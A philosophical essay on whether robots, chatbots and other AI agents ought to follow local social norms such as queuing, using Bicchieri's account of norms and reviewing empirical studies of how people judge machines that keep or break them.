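# Should AI Agents Follow Local Social Norms?

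## What a local social norm is

At a large European airport, a cleaning robot turned toward a café where three people were waiting in line to order, and headed for the gap between the first and second person. The man at the front stepped forward, and the two women behind him moved back to make room. The robot stopped and wiggled a little from side to side. One of the women widened the gap, but the robot still did not come through. After some seconds it swung left and went around the line, and the third person had to move out of its way. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes the episode, which was recorded by a camera on top of the robot as part of six hours of video of two commercial cleaning robots at work.

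The robot hit nobody, but a person who behaved the same way would have broken a rule that everybody in the line knew. Unwritten rules like this govern dress, speech and conduct wherever people meet, and many vary from place to place. Robots, driverless cars, chatbots and software agents now act in those same places. Should they follow the same rules as the people there, be exempt from them, or have rules of their own? The answer depends a lot on the kind of rule, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an unusually exact account of the different kinds.

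### Bicchieri's definition

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri starts from a rule, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough part of it consists of people who meet two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
- They prefer to follow it in such situations, provided that they believe enough others follow it (the empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (the normative expectation).

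For some people, the second expectation must include the possibility of a sanction, which is any penalty for breaking the norm, from a disapproving look to exclusion or violence. Bicchieri's later chapter *Diagnosing Norms*, in *Norms in the Wild* (2017), defines the normative expectation more precisely as a belief that others think one *ought* to conform, not only that they predict one will. It also specifies that these "others" are a reference network, the people whose conduct and opinion matter to the choice.

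A traveler walking up to the café has to see that the people in front of her are a queue, and know that people here are expected to respect queues. Usually a glance is enough. Brown and colleagues point out that the way people stand in a queue shows who is first, who is second and where a newcomer should go, and keeps others from skipping ahead by accident. The cleaning robot seems to have failed already at this step.

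Her empirical expectation is that people will wait their turn today, as she has watched them do at counters like this one. Her normative expectation is that the strangers in line think she should wait too. The rule is a social norm for her because her preference for following it depends on both expectations. She would like her coffee now, and if she found a crowd shoving toward the counter, she would probably shove as well.

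Bicchieri puts the same point in game theory. Social norms, on her account, belong to situations where interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Her model case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Read "cooperate" as waiting one's turn and "defect" as pushing in. Somebody who cares only about these payoffs pushes in regardless, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently:

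| Outcome | Payoff to self | Rank for a self-interested player | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Both push in | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Self pushes in, other waits | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Self waits, other pushes in | 0 | 4th | 4th |

The norm follower does best to wait among people who wait and push in among people who push in. Either pattern is stable once it is established. She cannot know beforehand which sort of person she is dealing with, so she acts on a guess and revises it when somebody pushes in. Laboratory results fit this account fairly well, since cooperation in repeated games of this type starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

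The definition doesn't require people to approve of a norm. People can follow a norm they dislike if they think others hold them to it. *Diagnosing Norms* cites a UNICEF study in which many caregivers who disapproved of physically punishing children still did it, with a median of 50 percent across countries.

Because the definition is relative to a population, a rule can be a norm in one group and not in another. A local norm holds in a particular place, community or setting but not everywhere. Queuing has many such norms. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) observes that first come, first served is the norm in many retail banks, yet some customers try to go ahead by pleading urgency, while people in other queues treat the same move as unacceptable and stop it aggressively. Queuing norms also differ between countries. *Waiting in line around the world* (Darden School of Business) reports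 that British queuing rules have appeared in the citizenship test, and that in Japan a seat on a ski lift may go up empty because nobody assumes that two strangers would share.

A local norm need not come from people nearby, though. Bicchieri mentions a Pakistani man who killed his daughter in Milan after living there for twenty years. He acted on the honor code of relatives and friends in his home village, and his Italian neighbors' opinion did not influence him. An AI agent that works in a mixed city therefore cannot tell from location alone which norms apply.

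### Habits, conventions, laws and moral rules

Many regular behaviors are not social norms. People put up umbrellas when it rains, for example, and would keep doing so if everyone else stopped. This is a habit, and Bicchieri calls it a custom when a whole population shares it.

A convention depends only on what other people do. On September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change went smoothly, presumably because no driver wanted to stay on the left once everyone expected others to keep right. Breaking a convention mostly hurts the person who breaks it, so people have little temptation to do so and little enforcement is needed. A queue is different because the person who cuts in gains by it.

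Laws are written down and carry formal penalties, but they can differ from what people expect of each other. *The Rules We Live By* describes a society where bribing officials is illegal but common and tolerated. Someone who wanted to fit in there would learn little from reading the law.

A moral rule is one that a person keeps whatever others do or think. Bicchieri gives the example of a rule against killing people one deeply dislikes. She concedes that even such commitments can give way under extreme conditions, as testimony from concentration camps shows, so the distinction between moral rules and social norms is not absolute. To tell them apart in practice, she looks at the excuses people offer. Someone who defends an unfair decision by saying that others are unfair too is treating fairness as a social norm.

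One act can fall under several of these headings. A driver who stops at a red light is following a convention, since the lights only work if everyone reads them the same way, and she is also obeying the law. Other drivers will call her an idiot if she runs the light, which is a sanction of sorts. She may also think it wrong to endanger people, and so would stop even if nobody else did. Clothing can also fall under different headings. "Dress-down Friday" is an optional fashion in one office, while a Los Angeles gang may punish a member who wears the wrong thing. The difference lies in people's reasons, which can't be learned just by watching them. It helps to ask what they would do if most of the people who matter to them did otherwise.

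### Sanctions, and how people learn norms

The psychologist Stanley Milgram had his students cut into lines at ticket counters. People responded with dirty looks, spoken protests and sometimes shoves. *Diagnosing Norms* puts the share of strongly negative reactions at more than half, while the Darden School of Business puts it at nearly half. The Darden account adds that the students often needed half an hour to work up the courage to cut in. Expecting a reproach was enough to make them hesitate, even before anyone had objected.

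People do not feel entitled to punish everything they dislike. Bicchieri compares two deals. In one, a newcomer pays the first person in line to let him in ahead of her. Everyone behind them waits longer, and Bicchieri's students react to the story with outrage. In the other, the last person in line pays the first to swap places. Nobody else waits longer, and although many still find the deal objectionable, they usually feel they have no right to complain.

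Sanctions can also be positive, such as liking, trust or respect. But sanctions are not the only reason people follow norms. Some people conform because they fear a penalty, some because they want to please, and some because they find the others' expectation reasonable. Only the last group can be relied on to conform when nobody is watching. Most norms also allow some deviation. For example, a 60–40 split may still pass as fair. The less a group agrees on the limits, the harder it is to predict how anyone will react to a deviation.

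Newcomers learn local norms mostly by trial and error. Rules such as not staring at passers-by, or not touching people one hardly knows while talking to them, are not written down in any code. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn because there is nothing to see when people obey them. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described an extreme case among the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help that they would then have to repay. An observer who counted acts of reciprocity would have missed the norm of repaying help, even though it explained why the Ik worked at night. An AI system that learns only from records of behavior faces the same difficulty.

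Once people have learned a norm, they apply it to similar situations, mostly without thinking. People who know not to cut into a line of cars at an intersection also know not to cut ahead of others waiting for a cab or in a pastry shop.

### Three questions about machines

Here, an AI agent is a system that selects actions, such as a path across a floor, a sentence or a booking, without a person choosing each one. It acts in public when its actions reach people other than those who run it. Many of these people never asked to deal with it. Robotics researchers call them "incidentally copresent persons", and the three travelers at the café are an example. A chatbot that answers anyone also acts in public, even though its users chose to open it, but a cleaning robot alone in a locked hall does not.

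The question of whether such an agent "should" follow a local norm combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the agent itself has a duty, whether its deployer (the company, agency or person who puts it to work) has one, and how the agent should be built.

Bicchieri's definition gives some reason to doubt that the agent itself has a duty, but it doesn't settle the matter. The definition refers to beliefs and preferences, which she treats as dispositions to act that need not be conscious, so a machine's lack of an inner life (if it does lack one) would not exclude it at once. But robots can already queue without estimating what people expect. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) trains a network to surround a line of people with a U-shaped virtual obstacle, so that the only open path to the counter runs behind the last person and is too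 narrow for anything but waiting. The robot then stands where a polite person would. This is norm compliance, which means behaving as a norm requires, whatever the motive or mechanism. Following a norm in Bicchieri's sense takes more than this, and having a duty would presumably take more still. She remarks that it is irrational to resent a faulty computer, but reasonable to resent the seller if he should have known about the defect and disclosed it.

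That remark points to the deployer. Brown and colleagues found that human cleaners at the airport handled the social side of the robots' work. They took over the controls when a robot got too close to people, and preferred to send it out at night, when the gates were quieter. A deployer can thus meet an obligation to passengers through scheduling, without changing the robot. It is less clear whether bystanders think of the deployer when they meet the robot. Babel, Hock and colleagues treat the robot as a proxy for someone else, and ask whether people who meet it think at all about the person it represents. Their cases include a friend's robot, a medical delivery robot and a robot waiting in a food queue.

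The design question remains even if the agent has no duties, and engineers have worked on it for decades. Xavier, a waist-high robot that a Carnegie Mellon team built in 1995, stood in line for coffee in its own building, according to The Independent's *The science of queuing*. *A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (Nakauchi and Simmons, 2000) explains the method. The team measured how much personal space people keep in a line, then used stereo cameras to recognize lines from that spacing. A robot with no provision for lines cuts in by default. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) describes a demonstration in which a conventional path planner drove straight to the front of an office desk, past the people waiting, while a modified planner joined the end of the line. The researchers had picked that end point by hand, so a human still had to recognize the line.

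A robot has options besides copying the human rule. In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each met a delivery robot at an elevator that could take only one of them. The robot cut in, kept to the order of arrival, or let the person go first although it had arrived earlier. On a seven-point scale of acceptance, participants rated cutting in at 4.10, keeping order at 5.31 and yielding at 5.20. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, so bystanders wanted the robot not to jump the queue but did not insist on going first. When the same participants played customers waiting for a delivery and saw the robot only on video, their ratings of the three behaviors did not differ significantly. The study was small, tested one person and one robot at a time, and had a researcher steer the robot, but it suggests that people in the queue and people the robot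 serves may judge the same design differently.

What people expect of the robot also matters. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 335 participants, again set at an elevator. People accepted the robot less when it went in first or issued a command. But most accepted an assertive robot and gave it priority if the researchers had told them beforehand to expect one and it asked politely. The researchers think the public may need to learn to expect such behavior in some cases, such as when a robot is carrying urgent medication. That would be an exemption, a deliberate decision not to hold the machine to a norm that binds people in the same setting, although a human courier with the same medicine might well get priority too.

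## Whether a norm made for people also covers a machine

An exemption only makes sense for a rule that would otherwise apply. Every social norm has addressees, the people whose conduct it regulates, and most have beneficiaries, the people who gain when the addressees comply. In countries where diners tip, diners are the addressees and waiters are the beneficiaries. A waiter needs no exemption from tipping diners, because the norm doesn't apply to waiters. So before asking whether to excuse a delivery robot from queuing, one has to ask whether robots are among the addressees of the queuing norm.

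The wording of a norm rarely helps decide whether it covers a machine, because people formed most of their norms when only people could keep or break them. The people who hold one another to a norm may or may not expect a machine to keep it too, and their expectations may differ from norm to norm. *Robots in a Civilized Society* (Rachum-Twaig and Somech, 2022) takes a similar approach to whether the law should require robots to keep social norms, first sorting human-robot interactions into types.

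### Human-human and human-AI norms

For chatbots, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, draw the distinction explicitly. They describe a norm along six dimensions:

- the culture it belongs to
- the situation it applies in, if it isn't general
- the kinds of agents involved
- whether it concerns behavior, belief or language
- whether its wording is a command or a description of what people do
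- whether law or informal pressure keeps people to it

The third dimension matters most here. A norm can be human-human (about how people treat one another), human-AI (about how an AI system should behave toward the people it deals with), or both.

Cheng and colleagues applied their labels to NormAd, an existing collection of etiquette rules from many countries. One Canadian rule is to avoid discussing personal wealth, relationships and political affiliations unless invited. They label it as both human-human and human-AI, and a chatbot that asked a user unprompted what she earned would breach it much as a stranger would. Other norms apply to AI systems in a changed form. For example, people may expect an AI system to be more deferential than a human in the same conversation. Still other norms don't apply to AI systems, and the examples they give are restaurant manners and physical conduct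 generally, since an AI system would not be dining out.

Some of these labels are debatable. The researchers class a Singaporean rule about addressing the eldest in the household politely as human-human only, but a chatbot can also talk to a grandmother, and there is no obvious reason she would mind rudeness from it less. Excluding norms about physical conduct makes sense for chatbots but not for robots, as the cleaning robot at the airport café showed. The researchers say the boundaries may shift as AI systems become able to do more.

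A chatbot can also give bad advice about a norm that does not apply to it. According to NormAd, a guest in Egypt shows appreciation for the host by leaving a little food on the plate. If a chatbot advises a traveler to finish everything out of politeness, a traveler who follows that advice will break the norm. The evaluation in *Cultural Compass* therefore scores a chatbot's advice about human-human norms separately from its own manners. The taxonomy offers less guidance on what those manners should be, because existing collections consist mostly of human-human norms and the team had few human-AI examples.

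In robotics, the norm of keeping to the right in a corridor seems to transfer unchanged, and a robot wheelchair has learned to do it by observing pedestrians. Personal space also matters around machines, but *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) points out that the distance at which people feel comfortable depends on a machine's size and speed, so a self-driving golf cart in a crowd may have to keep farther away than a small robot would. Politeness seems to matter more for some machines than others. In the experiments in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, polite behavior improved people's ratings of a mobile robot but not those of a robot arm, perhaps because the arm's ratings were already close to the top of the scale. The norm against disparaging or crass humor seems to be looser for robots. *Oh F**k! How Do People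 Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) cites earlier work in which robots got away with such humor better than humans did.

### What people expect of machines

Many norms depend on the relationship between the people involved. A boss may give an employee orders, for instance, but not the other way round. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) sorts such norms by four functions: care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. It argues that the right design for a social AI system depends on the role the system is meant to fill.

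In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 US adults about these four functions. Participants imagined the world in ten years and considered seven relationships, including coworkers, teacher and student, close friends and long-term romantic partners. For some participants both parties were human, and for others one party was a superintelligent AI. Everyone rated how far each party should, or should not, behave in line with each function.

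People often resisted norms of care and mating when one party was an AI, even in relationships where they strongly endorsed them between humans. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, so a human student would rank equal to an AI teacher. But each kind of norm carried over in part. Participants rejected romance between teacher and student about equally whether or not one was an AI, and their views on give and take between romantic partners hardly changed when one partner was an AI. The survey is a first look at one country, and it asked about an imagined superintelligence, so it may be a poor guide to what people want from current chatbots. Still, responses varied by norm and by role within one sample, which counts against any single answer to whether human norms cover machines.

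The best-known evidence concerns a much more drastic choice. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 participants in all. In the story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in a coal mine sees a train with failed brakes about to kill four miners. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill another miner. Participants expected the robot to make this sacrifice more strongly than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

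Later work supports the finding about blame better than the finding about what people expect. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) distinguish norm judgments, which concern what an agent may or should do, from blame judgments, which are made after the act and also depend on the agent's reasons, intention and ability to prevent the outcome. Only norm judgments bear directly on whether a norm has the same content for a machine. In their reanalysis of one of the 2015 experiments, 73.5 percent of participants called the switch permissible for the robot and 65.4 percent for the human, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also mention unpublished US replications in which the norms for robots and humans were indistinguishable.

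In a later version, the agent saves four miners by opening a chute, through which a single worker falls to his death. In the United States, 54.8 percent found this permissible for the robot and 56.8 percent for the human. In Japan the figures were 50.6 and 39.7 percent, so the Japanese participants did hold the robot to a somewhat different norm. The samples differed in more than nationality, since the Japanese were students and the Americans were online workers with an average age of about 37. Across both countries, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3 on a slider that presumably ran to 100), but blamed the two about equally for acting. They still blamed the robot more for opening the chute than for leaving it shut, so this doesn't mean that they preferred it to act.

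People's explanations for their answers may be more useful here than the averages. Some participants rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, saying for example that it was "just a robot" or that its designers were to blame. Fewer than 5 percent objected this way when explaining what the robot was permitted to do, but about 18 percent did when explaining how much blame it deserved, with a higher share in the United States than in Japan. So most people seem willing to treat a robot as subject to norms, including some who would not hold it responsible for breaking them.

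It is doubtful how far these results apply to any particular machine. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the mine story and found the difference in blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one with the same description. They also report that wording that emphasizes the victim can remove the effect. The available options matter too. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, which is hard to reconcile with a general demand that robots save the greatest number.

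Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants judged machines by the same standard as humans, blaming whichever had broken a norm. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. But nearly all of this research relies on short written stories. When Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, moved from stories to a laboratory, participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot.

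Researchers have studied everyday norms much less than trolley problems. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday norms with a study of Chinese preschoolers. It distinguishes "conventional" rules, such as queuing and tidiness, from moral rules against harm. (Bicchieri defines conventions more narrowly and would count queuing as a social norm.) The children heard about humans and robots who waited their turn or cut in line, then decided which of them a vehicle should spare and rated how appropriate the decision was. Their ratings were similar for humans and robots. In a second study, about moral behavior, children thought it more appropriate to save a bad human than a bad robot. These results would fit the idea that queuing rules cover anyone in the queue, while only beings that can suffer are owed protection from harm. But only 36 children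 took part in the first study, and the contrast between the two studies was not statistically significant.

People can also expect a machine to follow a norm without thinking that they owe it the same in return. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game in which the first player either ends the game, leaving both with 30 points, or trusts the second player, who can then share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The points were worth real money. Among Americans who had received such trust, 75 percent shared with a human but only 34 percent with an AI agent, although 83 percent had predicted that the AI agent would cooperate. The Americans seem to have expected machines to reciprocate without feeling fully bound to do the same for them. In Japan, 66 percent shared with a human and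 56 percent with an AI agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited the AI agent also felt guiltier about it than Americans did, at 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Whether following a norm requires caring about it

All of this assumes a machine can meaningfully follow a norm. Browning and LeCun doubt this in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*. Browning works on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was Meta's chief AI scientist when they wrote the essay.

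Much of human conversation, the essay argues, follows loose scripts, such as ordering in a restaurant or apologizing for being late, and social norms govern these scripts. People conform to the norms and are also bound by them, because someone who breaks one faces anger, gossip and a damaged reputation, and usually feels shame. A chatbot produces likely continuations of a text, adjusted according to human ratings, so its output tends to look appropriate. But a slightly different prompt can bring out insults or conspiracy theories, which are also likely continuations of something on the internet. The chatbot has no reputation to defend and no shame to restrain it, so it lacks the concern for others' opinion that, in the essay's view, makes a speaker trustworthy.

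The essay's examples are old, coming from GPT-3, the first ChatGPT, and the early chatbots in Bing and Google's Bard. Chatbots still break norms, but indifference alone is a poor explanation of how often they do. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the violation rates of three chatbots differed severalfold, though presumably none of them feels shame. The tests were only a demonstration and used another language model as the judge, but they suggest that much depends on how developers build and train a system.

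The claim that norms do not bind chatbots as they bind people is more plausible, but whether it matters depends on what others need from the norm. People in a queue need the robot to stay behind them, and the robot with the U-shaped virtual obstacle does that without caring about anything. The human motives in the essay are also less dependable than they look. Browning and LeCun remark that even self-interested jerks stay in line to avoid being shamed, but that motive is weak when nobody is watching. A machine that behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching would be more dependable.

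The essay is stronger on situations that nobody foresaw. Programmers can't list every way of saying the wrong thing, so they patch failures after they happen. Someone who cares what others think will notice a frown and stop, without needing a rule for that case. A machine would need some other way to detect that it has given offense and change course. The airport robot, which kept wiggling in front of a gap that people had already widened for it, had no such ability. But this ability requires sensitivity to other people's reactions, and the essay gives no strong reason to think that only a creature capable of shame could have that. People can also do some of the caring on the machine's behalf. The essay itself notes that programmers and their companies worry a great deal about their chatbots' reputations.

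Some norms require an attitude as well as an act. An apology is supposed to express regret, but Browning and LeCun observe that a chatbot may apologize for a correct answer if the user says it was wrong. Condolences and friendship are similar. A machine without feelings could at best imitate compliance with such norms, which may partly explain why participants in the survey by Reinecke and colleagues resisted care and romance from an AI. A machine can comply with norms about noise, distance and turn-taking without caring about them, because they mostly concern conduct.

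### Asking what the norm protects

One can ask what a norm protects and whether a machine would damage that by breaking the norm. If it would, the norm covers the machine; otherwise it doesn't. If the machine would cause the damage in a way people can't, the norm needs to be revised. Arnold and Scheutz similarly argue that a robot has to learn the spirit of a norm, and that this takes common-sense inference as well as data on how people behave.

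Surveys are still needed alongside this procedure, because the people who keep a norm usually know best what it is for, and they may disagree. A machine that disappoints a firm expectation can also upset people even if it does no other damage. But the procedure gives a reason for an answer, which is useful when survey results change depending on which drawing appears next to the question.

The norm of tipping can apply to an AI system even though the system doesn't dine. Cheng and colleagues conclude that restaurant manners in general have nothing to do with such a system. But where waiters depend on tips, tipping protects their income as well as conveying thanks. If a software agent orders dinner for someone and pays the bill without a tip, the waiter loses exactly as much as if the customer had left it out. The agent should therefore add the usual local tip or ask its user. The obligation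 is the customer's, and the agent merely carries it out. A robot waiter has no income to protect, so a customer who leaves it no tip does no damage unless the human staff share the tips.

The norm of speaking quietly in a library protects readers' concentration. A talking robot disturbs readers as much as a talking person does, so the norm covers it too. It also covers motor noise and warning beeps, although nobody needed a rule about these sounds because people don't make them. A robot that whispers while its wheels squeal still disturbs readers. It may also be reasonable to ask more of the robot than of a visitor, because it can easily show its answer on a screen. When the reading room is empty at night, the robot doesn't need to be quiet because there is no one to disturb.

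In many homes, people remove their shoes at the door to keep street dirt off the floor. A delivery robot wears no shoes, but its wheels bring in as much dirt as a visitor's soles, so it should clean them or hand over the parcel at the door. A robot vacuum that never leaves the apartment brings in no street dirt and has nothing to clean off. In a temple, bare feet may also be a sign of reverence. Clean wheels would protect the floor, but it is for the worshippers to say whether a machine that can't revere anything shows disrespect by rolling in. A deployer would do well to ask them before sending it inside.

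## Reasons for an AI agent to follow local norms

Even when a norm applies to a machine, the machine's deployer needs a reason to make it follow the norm. Many people have recommended that robots learn the norms of the places where they work, but they have mostly said less about why.

### Who has recommended it

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2008) was an early book-length case for machines with some moral competence. One approach it considers is to let a machine learn right and wrong from experience, somewhat as a child does. Bertram Malle applies the same comparison to local norms in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). He argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as people implicitly assume a newborn should. He thinks the task is manageable because robots will have narrow roles, so a robot in a senior home, for example, need not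 know how to behave in a kindergarten.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, invited comments on a draft of its guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2016. The first edition followed in 2019. Its passages on norms, which *A/IS culture and context* reproduces, give the most detailed advice of this kind ("A/IS" stands for autonomous and intelligent systems). The IEEE considers a universal set of norms unrealistic, but also warns against tailoring a system completely to each user. It says developers should study the community where the system will work, include its vulnerable groups, and keep updating their findings. For example, a care robot may check on one patient more often than another, but it should refuse a racist user's request for derogatory language. The IEEE would also give specialists in intercultural ethics a leading role on the committees that advise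 engineers.

The World Economic Forum article *How can we design social robots in the most ethical and equitable way?* (January 2026) recommends that robots behave and communicate in ways that match local expectations of respect and courtesy. It cites a survey of over 1,000 Dubai residents, run by the Dubai Future Foundation's laboratory. The Forum's page *Khalfan Belhoul* lists the article under Belhoul, who heads the foundation.

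*Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly careful survey, but it provides little evidence about norms. The researchers questioned 1,001 adults in English between December 2024 and February 2025 about robots that work partly on their own and partly under an operator's control. Participants imagined an ideal future Dubai and stated which robots it would have, where, and for which tasks. None of the question blocks the researchers list concerns whether a robot should queue, greet people properly or follow any other local custom.

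The sample is also unrepresentative by design. To hear from all the main communities, the researchers recruited between 157 and 174 people from each of six groups. Emiratis and South Asians each make up about a sixth of the sample, but Emiratis are about 8 percent of Dubai's population and South Asians are nearly 60 percent of the population of the United Arab Emirates. Weighting the groups by population would hardly change the 67.3 percent who accepted physical robots in customer service, since 67.1 percent of South Asians accepted them. It would probably lower the 56.9 percent who accepted avatars on screens, since only 48.0 percent of South Asians did.

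The Dubai Future Foundation's own report, *Social Robots and Society* (2026), correctly gives the figures for particular places, such as 74.5 percent support for robots in shopping malls and 69.6 percent in airports. But its statement that people most welcomed "clearly robotic designs" is misleading. Mechanical robots with a very humanlike shape came first, at 61.1 percent, but those with a less humanlike shape got only 42.6 percent, behind ultra-realistic androids at 50.4 percent. The report also includes advice from an expert workshop to define acceptable robot behavior together with local communities. That may well be good advice, but the report does not make the case for it.

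### Predictability

Malle lists three things that norms provide: guidance about what to do, predictability about what will happen, and coordination about who does what. One can turn this into an argument about machines:

1. People who share a space predict what others will do, and they base many of these predictions on local norms.
2. An agent that ignores these norms is hard to predict, so people near it have to slow down, watch it or move aside.
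3. A deployer should not make a shared space harder to use without a good reason.
4. So a deployer has a reason to make its agent follow the norms that people there use to coordinate.

The cleaning robot at the airport café caused this kind of trouble for everyone in line.

Malle mostly discusses how norms help robots predict people, rather than how they help people predict robots. Because norms make people more predictable, a robot has a reason to know them, but this is not yet a reason to follow them. For example, a robot that has learned that people step back when something heavy rolls toward them could use this knowledge to get through a crowd faster.

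A skeptic might also argue that people can predict many machines that follow no human norm. Nobody expects a tram to step aside, and trams cause little confusion because they always stay on their rails. In the elevator experiment by Babel and colleagues, most people gave way to a polite but assertive robot if they knew to expect it. So perhaps the deployer owes people only consistency, and a machine-specific rule (one that binds AI agents and has no equivalent for people) would work as well as the local norm.

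The reply is that people already know the local norm when the machine arrives. They would have to learn any other rule, and a traveler who meets a robot in a corridor has only a few seconds to do so. If manufacturers each chose their own rule, she would have to learn several. Babel's participants received an explanation beforehand, but passers-by usually don't. This reply seems right for airports and sidewalks, but it is much weaker for a warehouse or an apartment building, where the same people meet the same robot every day and could easily get used to a special rule.

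Predictability also depends on what people do rather than what they think they ought to do. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, the philosopher Laura Valentini makes the related point that stopping at red lights would be just as safe if people did it merely out of habit, without thinking they ought to. So where people profess a rule but mostly break it, predictability is a reason to follow the common practice instead of the rule.

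### Offense and harm

Breaking a norm can harm people by setting back their interests, such as when they lose their place in line, a tip or their concentration. It can also offend them, making them feel insulted, disgusted or embarrassed even if they lose nothing else.

1. Some breaches of local norms harm or offend the people present, even when a machine commits them.
2. A deployer should avoid harming or offending people if it can do so at a reasonable cost.
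3. Making the agent follow the norm is often the cheapest way to do this.
4. So a deployer often ought to make its agent follow the norm.

Few people would dispute that an AI agent should follow a local norm when breaking it would cause harm. Offense is harder to assess, partly because people know that a machine means nothing by what it does. A robot's breach may therefore offend less than a person's, as seems to happen with crass humor, but it can still offend. When Aymerich-Franch and colleagues asked people in Dubai why they accepted or rejected ultra-realistic androids, one respondent felt that talking to one would be like talking "with a dead person." Another wrote that God created humans and "robots should not resemble us for that reason."

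One worry is that the most easily offended people would make the rules. In the Dubai survey, 158 respondents opposed ultra-realistic androids in customer service and 505 favored them. It is not clear why the 158 should prevail just because they feel strongly. In a worse case, somebody might take offense when a robot serves a customer from an ethnic minority.

Neither case defeats the argument, because offense is only one reason among others. How much it counts depends on how strong it is, how many people feel it, and how easily they can avoid the machine. Visitors can walk past an android at a museum entrance, for example, but patients have to use a clinic's only check-in desk. Offense that consists in denying other people's equal standing should not count at all. The IEEE similarly requires that human rights constrain the norms that developers build in. Such a requirement is a hypernorm,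 a moral standard basic enough to determine which local norms may be followed. Deployers still have to use judgment in the many cases where some people sincerely object to a machine that others reasonably want.

### Respect for people's commitments

Suppose a robot cleans a temple at night, even though the worshippers don't allow machines inside, and they never find out. The robot has not confused, harmed or offended anyone. If its deployer still did something wrong, there must be some other reason to respect the rule.

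Valentini offers a reason to follow social norms in her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023). *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (Valentini, 2024), a summary of the book, considers three familiar principles: not exposing others to harm, honoring their legitimate expectations, and not free riding on their cooperation. These principles often give people a reason to do what a norm requires, but the norm itself is not that reason. For example, a waiter who knows that a customer never tips doesn't expect a tip, yet the tipping norm still applies to that customer. Similarly, Valentini feels obliged to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple even if they are new and perfectly clean.

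Her best case involves a camping trip. While the owner of a barbecue set is away for the day, the family in the next tent uses it, then puts everything back in order. The owner notices nothing. The family has had a feast at nobody's expense, but Valentini thinks that they did something wrong, even if not gravely so. She also doubts that morality by itself forbids such borrowing, since a society could just as well permit harmless use of other people's things. What makes it wrong, in her view, is that people here have a norm against it. Her explanation runs as follows, with the condition about cost taken from the later book:

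1. One has an obligation to respect other people's commitments, provided that these are authentic and morally permissible and that respecting them is not too costly.
2. Norms exist because people are committed to them, so whoever breaks a norm fails to respect those people's commitments.
3. So one has an obligation to follow the norms of a place, under the same conditions.

The obligation is *pro tanto*, meaning other considerations can outweigh it. A commitment, in Valentini's sense, is an intention strong enough to withstand some inconvenience. It is authentic if people would stand by it on reflection and it doesn't result from coercion or brainwashing. The obligation is stronger when the commitment is more central to people's lives, so swearing in a sacred place is worse than skipping a bus queue. The obligation also binds visitors who don't share the commitment. As an Italian living in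 Britain, Valentini felt that she should queue for the bus because the locals wanted things done that way.

Valentini's definition of a norm is narrower than Bicchieri's in that she requires enough people to believe in the rule. Bicchieri allows for norms that most people follow but dislike. The argument from respect gives no reason to follow such norms, because hardly anybody is committed to them. A deployer who relies on this argument therefore has to find out what people think of a rule as well as whether they follow it.

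Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that other people's commitments create obligations. She imagines a neighbor who parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. The wish is sincere, harmless and easy to satisfy, but Nieswandt sees not even a weak obligation to comply. She thinks any reason to stand still would more plausibly be the neighbor's happiness. She also asks why a conviction that doesn't bind others when it is private should bind them once it belongs to a convention. Finally, she finds the condition about the burden of complying too vague to guide anyone. Standing up for an anthem takes almost no effort, but a pacifist may find it very burdensome.

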